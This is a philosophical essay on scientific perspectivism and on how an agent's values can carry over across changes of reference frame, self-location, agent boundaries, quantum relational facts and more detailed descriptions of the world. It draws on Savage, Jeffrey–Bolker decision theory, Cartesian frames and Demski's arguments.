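An absolutist thinks that a perfect description of the table would leave out "left" and "right". It would include the fork's four tines and its distance from the plate, which everyone at the table can agree on. If two descriptions really conflict, the absolutist thinks that at least one of them is wrong, or that the conflicting part doesn't describe anything.

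Epistemic perspectivists keep "left" but analyze it as a relation between the fork, the plate and a viewer. Given the whole arrangement, including where everybody sits, you could work out what each person sees. You could also reconstruct the arrangement from several people's reports, as you can reconstruct a solid object from photographs. There is an absolute arrangement, but people have direct access only to views of it from particular positions.

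An ontic perspectivist thinks that some relative facts would be missing even from a complete absolute description. Ruyant illustrates this with the words "I" and "now". Suppose you have a full description of someone who must stop working because a meeting is about to start. You still won't get up until you realize that this person is you, now. Some philosophers argue that no absolute description contains this information, while others think you can restate it in absolute terms. Ruyant also counts several interpretations of quantum mechanics as ontic perspectivism because they make measurement outcomes relative to an observer or a physical system. *Moderate Physical Perspectivalism* (Adlam 2024) defends a more moderate view, on which only empirically meaningful descriptions, and not all facts, need a perspective.

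Radical relativists deny accessibility. For example, a radical relativist about cultures might say that outsiders can't understand another culture's moral reasons unless they convert to it, and that afterwards they can no longer compare it fairly with their original culture.

### Concrete and abstract perspectives

The perspectives at the restaurant are concrete, because each belongs to a particular viewer at a particular place and time. Hydrodynamics is an abstract perspective. Many people can share it, even in different centuries, and apply it to different liquids, and they keep it when they move to another place. A conceptual scheme, the set of concepts people use to describe some subject, is abstract in the same way.

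Ruyant argues that perspectivism works better for concrete perspectives than for abstract ones. To compare two perspectives, people need a way to relate them. Two people sitting at a table can relate their views through geometry, which is more abstract than either view and doesn't change from seat to seat. The perspectives of two scientific instruments can be related through a theory of how the instruments work. In Sandra Mitchell's example, scientists study protein structure with X-ray crystallography and nuclear magnetic resonance, and they can combine the results so that each method corrects the other. This gives them more information than the two methods have in common.

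The difficulty arises when the perspectives are themselves theories. Newton's mechanics conflicts with general relativity, but physicists can say that Newton's theory holds to a good approximation where speeds are low and spacetime is nearly flat. They say this in terms of general relativity, which they treat as the more accurate description and not as one perspective among others. If the theory used to relate two perspectives were itself relative to a perspective, we would need another theory to relate it to others, and so on. Ruyant concludes that perspectivism about the most abstract theories tends to collapse into either absolutism or relativism.

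A perspectivist could answer that perspectives can be connected without a single foundation, just as two people can translate between French and Japanese without a master language that contains both. Still, the translation has to work in fact, not just from the French point of view. Ruyant therefore seems right that some absolute facts are necessary, but they could be modest facts about how particular perspectives fit together rather than a theory of everything.

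By these definitions, some well-known perspectivists are absolutists. Ruyant puts Massimi in that group because she explicitly denies that there are perspectival facts and holds that only justification and the conditions for asserting a claim are relative. Giere's views on instruments are also absolutist. He wrote that if two instruments disagree about the same thing, scientists conclude that one of them is malfunctioning and try to find the fault, which they would have no reason to do if they thought each instrument had its own truth.

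### Successful models that contradict each other

Realists usually take a theory's success as a sign that it is at least roughly true. This inference becomes awkward when several successful models describe the same object in incompatible ways. The philosopher Margaret Morrison pressed this problem in 2011 with the example of the atomic nucleus, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her argument.

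Physicists have more than two dozen models of the nucleus, and most of them are incompatible with one another. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of classical fluid and makes some successful predictions, although physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object. The shell model treats it as a quantum object but doesn't always predict or explain its behavior successfully. Giere's view suggests that the nucleus is classical from one perspective and quantum from the other. Morrison objects that the nucleus has a definite structure, which can't be both, so the success of these models doesn't show what it is really like. She concludes that perspectivism is a new name for instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for prediction and needn't describe anything.

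Anjan Chakravartty objected to perspectivism by appealing to dispositions. Salt is soluble in water even though it won't dissolve when the water is already saturated, because solubility is a disposition that shows only under suitable conditions. It doesn't vary with perspective. If successful models describe different dispositions of the same object, they don't contradict each other, so an ordinary realist can accept them all and there is nothing for perspectivism to explain.

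Together, the two objections pose a dilemma for perspectivists. If the models really conflict, they look like mere tools, and if they don't, traditional realism can account for them. Perspectivists have replied in several ways.

Giere could reject Morrison's assumption that the nucleus has definite properties independently of any model. He would avoid the contradiction, but he would give up much of what made the view a form of realism, and he would have to explain why the nucleus seems to have such properties.

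Alexander Rueger proposes that the models ascribe relational properties, which an object has only in relation to something else. This is close to Chakravartty's solution, and in Ruyant's terms it is epistemic perspectivism. *Ecological Perspectivism* (Malavolta e Silva, Moreira de Carvalho and Sabadin Ferreira, 2025) develops a similar idea, in which science describes what the world allows people to do with their particular instruments and abilities. The relational reply seems to work for the nucleus only after some rewording. "The nucleus is a classical fluid" is false in every context, but "in some experiments the nucleus behaves much as a drop of fluid would" can be true, and a physicist who prefers the shell model can accept it. The reply preserves what the liquid drop model gets right about the nucleus's behavior, but not its description of what the nucleus is.

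Massimi answers Chakravartty by granting that electrons really have charge and asking how anyone knows it. Suppose a physicist believes in electric charge because it best explains the readings of an electrometer, an instrument for measuring charge. The physicist must then believe that the electrometer is accurate. Comparing its readings with the charge it reports can't show this, because that charge comes from the same readings. Physicists instead check the wiring, calibrate the meter and draw on what they know about magnets and their own eyesight. That background is their perspective, and they need it even if the properties they discover are exactly as Chakravartty describes. The reply is good, but it moves the disagreement from what the world is like to how people know about it, where many realists would have little reason to object.

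Massimi argues against Morrison that the contradiction depends on two assumptions about models. One is that the parts of an accurate model must correspond one-to-one with parts of its target. The other is that a model is true because it ascribes to its target the essential properties the target actually has. Massimi rejects both and holds that scientists use models such as those of the nucleus to explore what is possible, so two models can explore different possibilities without contradicting each other about what is actual. Over time, communities that use many such models find phenomena that keep turning up, and she holds that they should be realists about these phenomena. Her reply leaves a gap, because she still says that models are about their targets, but without the one-to-one correspondence it is not clear what makes them so.

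### Two explanations of the nerve signal

Assessing one perspective's claims from another is harder when neither side accepts the other's assumptions. Holland and colleagues describe such a dispute about how signals travel along nerves. The standard account descends from a 1952 model by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who represented the nerve membrane as an electric circuit. On this account, the signal is a change in voltage caused by charged atoms, mainly sodium and potassium, flowing through the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge, stays constant.

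A group of biophysicists instead models the signal as something like a sound wave traveling in the membrane. As the wave passes, the membrane becomes denser and then returns to its earlier state. This would explain why nerves release heat and then reabsorb some of it, which the electrical model can't account for, and why they briefly swell and shorten. But the sound-wave model requires the membrane's capacitance to change. The two models also differ on whether the process is thermodynamically reversible, so their claims can't all be true of the same signal.

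Massimi's two contexts don't help much in choosing between the electrical model and its rival, because the assumption about capacitance is what the assessors dispute. Holland and colleagues prefer an account by Juha Saatsi, who measures progress by how many questions scientists can answer about what would have happened if things had been different. The electrical model let scientists answer many such questions, such as how changing a sodium channel's structure affects the signal. Its rival drew attention to questions about capacitance that researchers had neglected. Saatsi's account explains why science can benefit from perspectives that contradict each other, but it doesn't settle the realist's question of what the signal is.

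### Do perspectives converge?

Massimi expects scientists from different perspectives to negotiate and sometimes agree on what exists. Angela Potochnik, in a critical notice of Massimi's book, questions how often this happens. Massimi defines perspectives broadly, to include methods and principles of justification, so two communities that manage to negotiate may already share most of a perspective. Many communities don't negotiate at all. Potochnik cites Helen Longino's study of research on aggression, in which behavioral geneticists, molecular geneticists and neuroscientists each define aggression differently, to suit their own tools and aims. They seem to do their work without agreeing on a definition.

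Potochnik also doubts that natural kinds are what science discovers. Massimi allows a kind to gain or lose members over time, but different sciences may sort the same things into groups that cut across one another, each useful for its own purpose, so there may be no single kind for them to converge on. Potochnik suggests that science might still give knowledge of real patterns, which things can share in some respects and not in others. She treats how often different classifications pick out the same kind as an empirical question. This seems right, and the answer probably varies by subject. Chemists and physicists agree fairly well about which atoms are carbon, while researchers on aggression may never need to agree about which behaviors count as aggressive.

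Hasok Chang's more fundamental criticism is that what exists, and not just how people justify their beliefs about it, depends on a perspective. Chang argues that people can think about nature only through concepts, and that they choose among several conceptual frameworks according to their interests. (David Danks similarly argues that people's goals shape their concepts.) These frameworks are often incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure by which to compare them, and each can offer its own true account of a subject. According to Cat's review of *Understanding Perspectivism*, Chang contrasts this view with Massimi's, in which what makes scientists' claims true is a reality they could represent without a perspective.

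Chang is right that nobody can describe the world without concepts. That doesn't mean concepts determine what is there, just as needing eyes to see the Baptistery doesn't mean the building's existence depends on eyes. Giere's analogy with color vision depended on contributions from both the world and the viewer, and Chang leaves no way to tell the two apart.

The claim about incommensurability would make the view relativist by Ruyant's definition if it meant that people in one framework couldn't know even part of what people in another represent. Thomson's case suggests that they often can. Physicists today don't believe in the ether, but they can still explain what Thomson meant by "corpuscle" and why he refused to call it an electron.

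## Can values survive a change of reference frame?

A change of reference frame is the easiest change to adapt a utility function to, because a known formula converts every position, time and speed in one frame into its counterpart in another without losing information. An agent can still go wrong if its utility function includes something that varies between frames.

### Invariant and covariant utility functions

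Let *x* describe an outcome in one frame, and let *g* be a change of frame, so that *gx* describes the same outcome in another. A utility function *U* is invariant if

$$U(gx) = U(x)$$

for every admissible *g*. The agent can then use one formula in every frame and always get the same number. The diamond machine's count of carbon atoms is invariant in this sense, while a diamond's speed is not.

A covariant utility function has its own formula in each frame, and a rule links the formulas. If *U* is the formula in the original frame and *U<sub>g</sub>* is the formula after the change *g*, the rule is

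$$U_g(gx) = U(x)$$

Suppose an agent wants a diamond placed 3 meters from the west wall of a room 10 meters wide. If it switches to measuring from the east wall, it has to change the 3 in the formula for its goal to a 7 to keep wanting the same thing. If it keeps the 3, it will put the diamond in the wrong place.

### Counting diamonds at midnight

Special relativity gives a less obvious example. Suppose an agent values the number of diamonds that exist at midnight, when a certain clock strikes twelve. One diamond lies beside the clock. Another is at rest 3 light-years away, and something destroys it one year after midnight in the clock's frame. In that frame, two diamonds exist at midnight.

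Now consider a frame that moves towards the distant diamond at 0.6 of the speed of light. It also sets its time to zero when the clock strikes. If *t* is the time of an event in years and *x* its distance from the clock in light-years, both in the clock's frame, then its time in the moving frame is

$$t' = \frac{t - 0.6x}{\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2}} = 1.25\,(t - 0.6x)$$

The moving frame's midnight falls at *t* = 1.8 at the distant diamond, where *x* = 3. By then that diamond has been gone for 0.8 years, so only one diamond exists at midnight in the moving frame. In that frame, the destruction happens at *t′* = 1.25 × (1 − 1.8) = −1, a year before midnight.

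In special relativity, whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on the reference frame. "The number of diamonds at midnight" is therefore incomplete without a frame, just as "the fork is on the left" is incomplete without a viewpoint, and counts made in different frames can differ without either being wrong.

One repair is to specify the clock's frame. An agent using the moving frame then has to count diamonds along the line *t′* = −0.6*x′*, where *x′* is distance in its own frame. It checks for the distant diamond 2.25 years before its own midnight, when the diamond still exists, so it again counts two. This utility function is covariant, and it preserves the original value if the designers meant that clock.

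The other repair is to value something invariant. Suppose each diamond carries its own clock from its creation to its destruction. All frames agree on what these clocks read at both events, so they agree on the total time for which diamonds exist:

$$T = \sum_i \int d\tau_i$$

where *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the time on diamond *i*'s clock. But an agent that maximizes *T* wants something different. It would rather have one diamond that lasts a year than a million diamonds that exist for one second around midnight, because a million seconds is less than twelve days. It would also prefer to leave its diamonds at home. A diamond that spends ten years, by the clock at home, on a round trip at 0.6 of light speed adds only eight years to the total.

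According to Ruyant's *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract*, physicists are commonly absolutists about frames, regarding only the invariant parts of a description as real. Epistemic perspectivism, which keeps the observer in the description, seems better suited to values. The number of diamonds at midnight by a particular clock is still a fact that anyone can calculate. Invariance also doesn't determine what the agent should want, since the number of diamonds that ever exist and whether any exist at all are invariant too.

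Designers also cannot test for invariance once and for all. In Newton's physics every frame shares the same time, so a designer in 1900 would have found that the number of diamonds at midnight was invariant. Einstein's theory changed the formula for converting between frames, which changed which quantities are the same in every frame.

### Values about who and where the agent is

Some values refer to the agent itself, such as wanting to stay alive or find the way home. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that even a complete description of the world can't capture these values.

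Philosophers usually treated beliefs and desires as attitudes towards propositions, and Lewis understood a proposition as a set of possible worlds. On this view, believing that a glue dissolves in acetone means believing that you live in one of the worlds where it does. Lewis imagined two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, so each lacks some knowledge that isn't knowledge of a proposition.

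The same holds for desire. Suppose both gods like their world exactly as it is. If one of them also wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more, but he wouldn't want the world to be any different.

This affects decisions too. Lewis borrows from John Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens works out that he is one of two such people. One is at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other is in the Widener library, where it is up. Suppose both go down. That is good for Lingens if he is the one at Stanford and bad if he is the one in Widener, but both cases belong to the same world, so a utility function that takes only worlds as inputs has to give them the same value.

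Lewis assigns utilities to centered worlds, which are worlds with one inhabitant marked as the agent, and leaves the rest of decision theory unchanged. He concedes that Perry's theory works as well, though he finds it more complicated, so the argument doesn't depend on this notation.

Write *u(w,i)* for the value of world *w* to inhabitant *i*. Suppose two machines have the same program, and each wants to keep itself running. If machine 1 is running in *w* and machine 2 is off, then *u(w,1)* = 1 and *u(w,2)* = 0. Let *σ* be the operation that exchanges the machines' situations. Then

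$$u(\sigma w, 2) = u(w, 1)$$

This has the same form as the rule for covariant utility functions, but in the relativity example *gx* was another description of the same outcome. Here *σw* is a different outcome, in which machine 2 is running and machine 1 is off. Covariance therefore doesn't make the machines agree, since they share a goal only in the sense that two chess players both want to win.

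The goal can't be made invariant without changing it. If *u(w,i)* were the same for every inhabitant, it would no longer favor the agent. Adding up the values for all the machines gives an invariant goal, the number of machines running, but a machine with that goal would switch itself off to save two others.

Replacing "me" with a name also gives an invariant goal. "Keep machine 1 running" and "keep me running" lead machine 1 to the same choices as long as it knows its number. But suppose there is only enough power for one machine, and the machine choosing which one gets it doesn't know whether it is machine 1 or machine 2. If its goal is "keep me running", it takes the power. If its goal is "keep machine 1 running" and it thinks it is equally likely to be either machine, it has no reason to prefer either choice.

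The word "now" causes similar trouble within a single agent. Lewis describes looking forward to the end of a season of graduate admissions and to thinking "Thank goodness that's over". He wants to be located after it, which is true of him at some times and not at others. An agent that values only the diamonds existing now would give up a hundred of tomorrow's diamonds to have one more today, and tomorrow it would regret the trade. Its ranking of whole histories changes even though its formula doesn't, so anyone who wants an agent's values to be stable has to decide whether the formula or the ranking should stay fixed.

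### Where the agent ends

A value that mentions the agent also requires a boundary around the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on where an observer draws its boundary, which variables the observer uses to trace the causes of its actions, and what the observer counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal and as adapting to circumstances. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that as its goal.

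*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a reference frame, as Abel and colleagues claim, it is a property of the perspective and not of the system. Frame dependence alone doesn't imply this. Velocity also depends on a frame, and physicists consider it objective. But physicists have a formula for converting velocities between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames to future work. The objection has some force until someone supplies that definition.

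The boundary between agent and environment, at least, already has a mathematical treatment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set *A* of things the agent can do, a set *E* of states the environment can be in, and a function that takes each pair (*a*, *e*) to a possible world *a·e* in a set *W*. Different frames can draw the boundary differently for the same set of worlds. For example, the agent can be a whole team in one frame and a single player in another, with the teammates as part of the environment.

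Suppose that one robot digs for diamonds and another cuts them, and that their choices produce these numbers of finished stones:

| | Careful cutting | Quick cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Dig north | 10 | 0 |
| Dig south | 6 | 5 |

If the agent is the pair of robots, it can choose any of the four worlds, so it digs north and cuts carefully. If the agent is only the digger, the cutter's choice is part of the environment. A digger that considers both kinds of cutting equally likely expects 5 stones from the north and 5.5 from the south, so it digs south. Moving the agent's boundary changes the best action but not the number of stones in each world.

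Garrabrant and colleagues don't build utility into their theory, but their definitions imply when a valuation carries over. If *U* assigns a number to each world in *W*, then *U(a·e)* is defined for every frame over *W*, wherever the boundary lies. If the new frame uses coarser worlds, with a function *p* that puts each old world into a group, *U* carries over only if it never distinguishes worlds within a group:

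$$p(w) = p(w') \;\Rightarrow\; U(w) = U(w')$$

In one example, someone enjoys apples and oranges equally but likes chocolate more. A coarse description can treat the two fruits as one outcome without affecting that person's values, as long as it keeps chocolate separate.

The worlds must also record everything the agent cares about. Garrabrant and colleagues usually treat two acts as the same if they lead to the same world in every environment. An agent that objects to lying, even when the lie has no further effects, therefore needs worlds that record whether it lied.

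Goals about the agent's own powers are more fragile. In Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent controls a fact if one of its options guarantees the fact and another rules it out, whatever the environment does. It observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it can follow one when the fact holds and the other when it doesn't. Garrabrant proves that an agent can't observe anything it controls. Suppose a person can see whether it is raining before deciding whether to take an umbrella. If we redraw the boundary so that the agent includes the weather, the agent controls the rain and no longer observes it. An agent with only one option observes everything, because every conditional plan it can form uses that same option, so a machine with the goal of observing as much as possible, in this sense, could succeed by having no choices.

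In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, an agent's values can depend on where we draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that shrinks the image of a game screen before learning from it. The shrinking step can count as part of the program or part of its environment, and this choice affects the optimal value function, which gives the best expected future reward from each state. In Jiang's simplest example, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. The situations have values of 1 and 0 if the agent receives a description that distinguishes them, but if the environment has already blurred them together, there is a single situation worth 0.5.

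The average reward is 0.5 under both descriptions, and the reward can never be negative. Yet a standard guarantee of the program's performance gives 0.5 under one description and −0.5 under the other. Jiang replaces it with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the boundary. A learned value function is tied to a particular boundary, so it seems safer for designers to store an agent's goals as a valuation of outcomes.

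### When the facts themselves are relative

These changes of frame all assume a common set of events or worlds. Relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation Carlo Rovelli introduced in 1996, calls this assumption into question. In its usual form, it holds that physical facts exist only relative to physical systems.

Suppose Alice measures a particle in a sealed laboratory. If the result is 0, a machine leaves a diamond alone, and if it is 1, the machine burns the diamond. Alice sees a single result. Bob, who is outside, describes the laboratory as a superposition, a combination of both possibilities:

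$$a\,|0, \text{diamond}\rangle + b\,|1, \text{ash}\rangle$$

Bob will find the diamond with probability |*a*|<sup>2</sup> when he opens the door. He and Alice differ in more than wording. As Emily Adlam explains in *What Kind of Relationality does Quantum Mechanics Exhibit?* (2025), if Alice has seen a 0, she is certain that measuring the particle again would give 0, while Bob is not, and standard quantum mechanics supports each one's predictions about their own measurements.

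On the usual relational view, the diamond exists relative to Alice, but relative to Bob there is no fact yet about whether it survived. Ruyant notes in *Perspectivism, Concrete and Abstract* that they differ in whether a quantity has a definite value, not in which value it has. A utility function that counts diamonds is therefore defined for Alice and undefined for Bob. Bob can still make decisions, because he can calculate how many diamonds to expect when he opens the door.

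Bob has a worse problem if he cares about what Alice sees. Adlam and Rovelli (2022) point out in *Information is Physical* that earlier versions of the theory made it meaningless to compare two systems' facts except relative to a third. If Bob asks Alice about her result, the answer he hears will always match what he finds in the laboratory, so he learns nothing from it about what she saw. This would also undermine the evidence for the theory, because nobody could rely on other people's reports or even on their own memories. Under those versions, no rule connects the facts relative to Alice with the facts relative to Bob, so his concern for her isn't even covariant.

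Adlam and Rovelli propose dropping the ban on comparisons and adding a postulate called cross-perspective links. If Alice has measured a variable and her record of the result is intact, anyone who measures the record will get the same result. Events such as the diamond's survival become facts for everyone, although quantum states remain relative. They compare a quantum state to the phrase "my mother", which refers to different people depending on who uses it. An agent could then define its utility function over events and use quantum states to predict them.

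*The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2026) emphasizes that the links hold only while the record lasts. In principle, Bob could erase Alice's result by performing an interference experiment on the whole laboratory. Nobody can do this to a person, but it is easy when the "observer" is a single particle. Adlam and Rovelli hold that the erased event still happened. An agent could still care about it, just as someone could care about a name on a plaque that has left the solar system.

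Markiewicz and Żukowski (2023), in *Relational Quantum Mechanics with Cross-Perspective Links Postulate*, argue that the links turn Alice's result into a hidden variable, a fact that determines later measurements but is missing from Bob's quantum state. This would contradict the theory's claim that Bob's superposition properly describes the laboratory. Adlam's account suggests the reply that a quantum state describes how a system would interact with Bob, not everything that has already happened, and that his superposition predicts the right frequencies over many repetitions. This reply preserves the predictions, but accepting it means granting that the quantum state leaves out a fact, which is a large part of the objection.

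Others doubt that the links make outcomes objective. *Quantum Measurement without Ontology* (2026) holds that they wouldn't, even if they helped observers agree. It also reports Riedel's argument that the links rule out absolute facts even about relative outcomes. *Relative Information, Relative Facts* (2025) instead keeps all facts relative and explains the apparently objective world as robust agreement between perspectives.

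This dispute matters little to an agent that only wants to find diamonds when it opens doors, because the predictions for its own observations are the same either way. It matters more to an agent that cares about what other people experience, because without the links, nothing Alice could tell Bob would give him evidence of whether she is happy.

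## Can values survive a more detailed description of the world?

When an agent changes its reference frame, it only puts the same information in another form, but when it learns more about the world, it acquires distinctions that its utility function may not cover. The mildest case of such learning is a refinement, which only splits old possibilities into finer ones, as when the diamond machine learns about carbon-14. Everything the agent valued is still there, but the extra detail can change which action looks best.

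### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) describes a decision as a table. The rows are the agent's possible acts, the columns are the states the world might be in, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. The agent gives each state a probability and each outcome a utility, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A complete table would describe what Savage called the grand world, with a column for every way the whole world might be. Real tables describe a small world, in which each column groups many states that differ in details the agent ignores.

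How safe this is depends on the problem. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer of tin cans, who can be sure of having found the design that uses the least tin, with the maker of a flight control system, who faces complex and uncertain operating conditions.

Leaving out a detail can reverse the agent's choice. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and can either release a moth that might eat it or keep digging it up by hand. The conservationist considers two states, one where the moth would eat the cactus and one where it wouldn't. Suppose these are equally likely, and that the utility is 10 if the moth eradicates the cactus, −2 if the moth doesn't eat it, and 0 for digging. Releasing the moth then has an expected utility of 4, so it looks like the better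 choice.

But a moth that ignores the cactus might eat native plants instead. Suppose that would be worth −30, and that it accounts for half of the second state:

| | Moth eats the cactus (0.5) | Moth starves (0.25) | Moth eats native plants (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 10 | −2 | −30 |
| Keep digging | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the moth is now worth 5 − 0.5 − 7.5 = −3, so the conservationist should keep digging. (In the real case, in Australia in the 1920s, the moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other imported predators turned out badly.)

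The conservationist's mistake was to treat "the moth ignores the cactus" as a final outcome, when its value depended on what else might happen. Coarse columns alone didn't cause the mistake, because the two-column table would have given the same answer as the three-column one if the conservationist had valued that outcome at −16, the average of −2 and −30.

It is hard to know when an outcome is final. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, discusses Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. How much you want the swim depends on how likely you think you are to get a cramp, and how bad a cramp would be depends on how likely you would be to drown. Complete possible worlds might serve as final outcomes, but an agent that is still learning physics can't list them. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, aim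 more modestly to find conditions under which a decision-maker whose awareness grows over time can rely on a small world for a particular decision.

### Desirability without a list of worlds

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without final outcomes. In Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms, beliefs and values both attach to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Each proposition *A* has a probability *P(A)* and a desirability des(*A*), which measures how welcome the news would be that *A* is true. Now partition *A* into cells *A*<sub>1</sub>, *A*<sub>2</sub> and so on, exactly one of which is true if *A* is. The averaging rule says that

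$$\mathrm{des}(A) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid A)\,\mathrm{des}(A_i)$$

for every such partition.

Suppose a swimmer has a 10 percent chance of a cramp. A swim without a cramp has a desirability of 10, and a swim with one has −20. The desirability of the swim is then

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7$$

Now split the swim with a cramp according to whether the swimmer drowns. Say that 1 percent of swimmers with cramp drown, which has a desirability of −1010, and that surviving a cramp has −10. These average to −20, as they should. Among all swims, the three cells have probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, so the desirability of the swim is

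$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.099 \times (-10) + 0.001 \times (-1010) = 7$$

It hasn't changed, because the new cells' probabilities add up to the old cell's probability and their desirabilities average to its old desirability. Splitting drowning further wouldn't change it either.

An agent can therefore start from a partly detailed description of the world. It can assign one desirability to the swim and another to the cramp, and only has to keep them consistent as it considers more detail. Bolker's axioms also require that every proposition that could be true can be split into more specific ones. No proposition then describes a single complete world, so the theory has no equivalent of Savage's final outcomes.

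Jeffrey's theory also requires the agent to imagine less. Savage's agent has to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states, including impossible ones. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of controlling whether there is a nuclear attack by flipping a coin. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions using the probabilities it already gives them, and we can still infer something about those probabilities from its ranking. Suppose you are indifferent between *A* and *B*, which can't both be true, and would prefer a third possibility *C*. If you are also indifferent between "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*", you must think *A* and *B* equally likely. If you thought *A* was likelier, you would prefer "*B* or *C*", because it would give you a better chance of getting *C*.

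The main objection to the theory is that it treats evidence as if it were a cause. Suppose you and a twin who thinks like you each choose to act nice or nasty. You both get 5 if you are both nice and 1 if you are both nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you think there is a 90 percent chance that your twin will choose as you do, being nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and being nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty.

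Broome grants that this may be a good objection to a theory of decision, but thinks it doesn't count against a theory of valuation. It would be good news that you were going to be nice, even if that isn't what you should choose. This seems enough for specifying values, since an agent could state its values as desirabilities and use a different rule to choose its acts.

### Agents that never reach the lowest level

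In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory suits agents that never reach a lowest level of description. He argues against what he calls reductive utility, the view that a rational agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe and a utility function that gives each configuration a number a computer could calculate. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, its utility function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks.

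Demski starts from what the agent can think about. The agent infers both chairs and quarks from its senses, so it can have beliefs and desirabilities about chairs without reducing them to quarks. "There is a diamond on the bench" could have a desirability before anyone discovered the nucleus, and still have it afterwards. Demski points out that the agent therefore doesn't need a view from nowhere, which perspectival realists also think nobody can have.

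Demski also thinks it is too strict to require that the utility of a whole world be computable. Suppose pushing a button is worth 10, on any day, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that reads a history day by day can return 10 when it finds a push, but if there is no push it will search forever. An agent can still have an expectation without reading an infinite history. Suppose it begins with a probability of 1/2 that it will never push the button, 1/4 that it will push it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The desirability of its future starts at 0, falls to about −3.3 after one day without a push, and falls to −6 after two.

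A reviewer commenting below Demski's essay agrees that utility functions over microscopic physics are a problem, but calls the Jeffrey–Bolker theory at best a hint of a solution. In the reviewer's view, a full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and include proofs that such an agent behaves well. Demski hopes to get these from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical claims, but the reviewer thinks he hasn't yet shown that this works. The reviewer also denies that we have to give up utility functions, and offers infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps them and handles changes of ontology, though with caveats.

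The reviewer is not convinced by the button either. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. A computer can easily calculate whether the agent will have pushed it by a given day, but no computer can calculate the probability that the agent will ever push it, which is Chaitin's constant. So expectations can be as uncomputable as utilities. Demski later explained that the essay had combined three separate points and set up a false dichotomy to illustrate them. The point about computability matters least for refinement.

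The criticism about language matters more. Bolker's theory assumes that the agent already has every finer proposition into which "there is a diamond on the bench" can be split. A machine with no concept of neutrons doesn't yet have any propositions about carbon-14 for the averaging rule to apply to.

### The same preferences with different beliefs and values

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory has a price, which is that an agent's preferences don't determine its probabilities and desirabilities. If *P* and des fit the agent's ranking of propositions, so do

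$$P^*(X) = P(X)\,(c\,\mathrm{des}(X) + d), \qquad \mathrm{des}^*(X) = \frac{a\,\mathrm{des}(X) + b}{c\,\mathrm{des}(X) + d}$$

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions:

$$ad - bc > 0, \qquad c\,\mathrm{des}(T) + d = 1, \qquad c\,\mathrm{des}(X) + d > 0 \text{ for every } X$$

Here *T* is the proposition that is true whatever happens. The first condition preserves the ranking, the second makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the third keeps them positive. The averaging rule still holds because *P\**(*X*) des\*(*X*) equals *P*(*X*)(*a* des(*X*) + *b*), which is additive over the cells of any partition.

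Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that a box is empty, with a desirability of 0, and that it contains a large diamond, with a desirability of 1. The desirability of *T* is then 0.5. Let *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, which meets all three conditions:

| | Empty box | Large diamond |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| des | 0 | 1 |
| *P\** | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
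| des\* | 0 / 0.5 = 0 | 1 / 1.5 = 2/3 |

An agent might give the diamond a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, or a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 2/3. In both cases it would rather learn that there is a diamond than learn nothing, and rather learn nothing than learn that the box is empty. Its preferences can't show which probability and desirability it assigns.

Jeffrey discusses these changes in his book under the heading "Perspective Transformations of Desirability". In the terms used for reference frames, the ranking is invariant, while probability and desirability are covariant.

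Ordinary learning doesn't separate the two versions. After an agent learns that *E* is true, it ranks propositions of the form "*X* and *E*", which both versions already ranked the same way. But the difference matters if someone extracts the desirabilities and combines them with probabilities from another model. A machine might do this when it serves a person whose beliefs are less accurate than its own.

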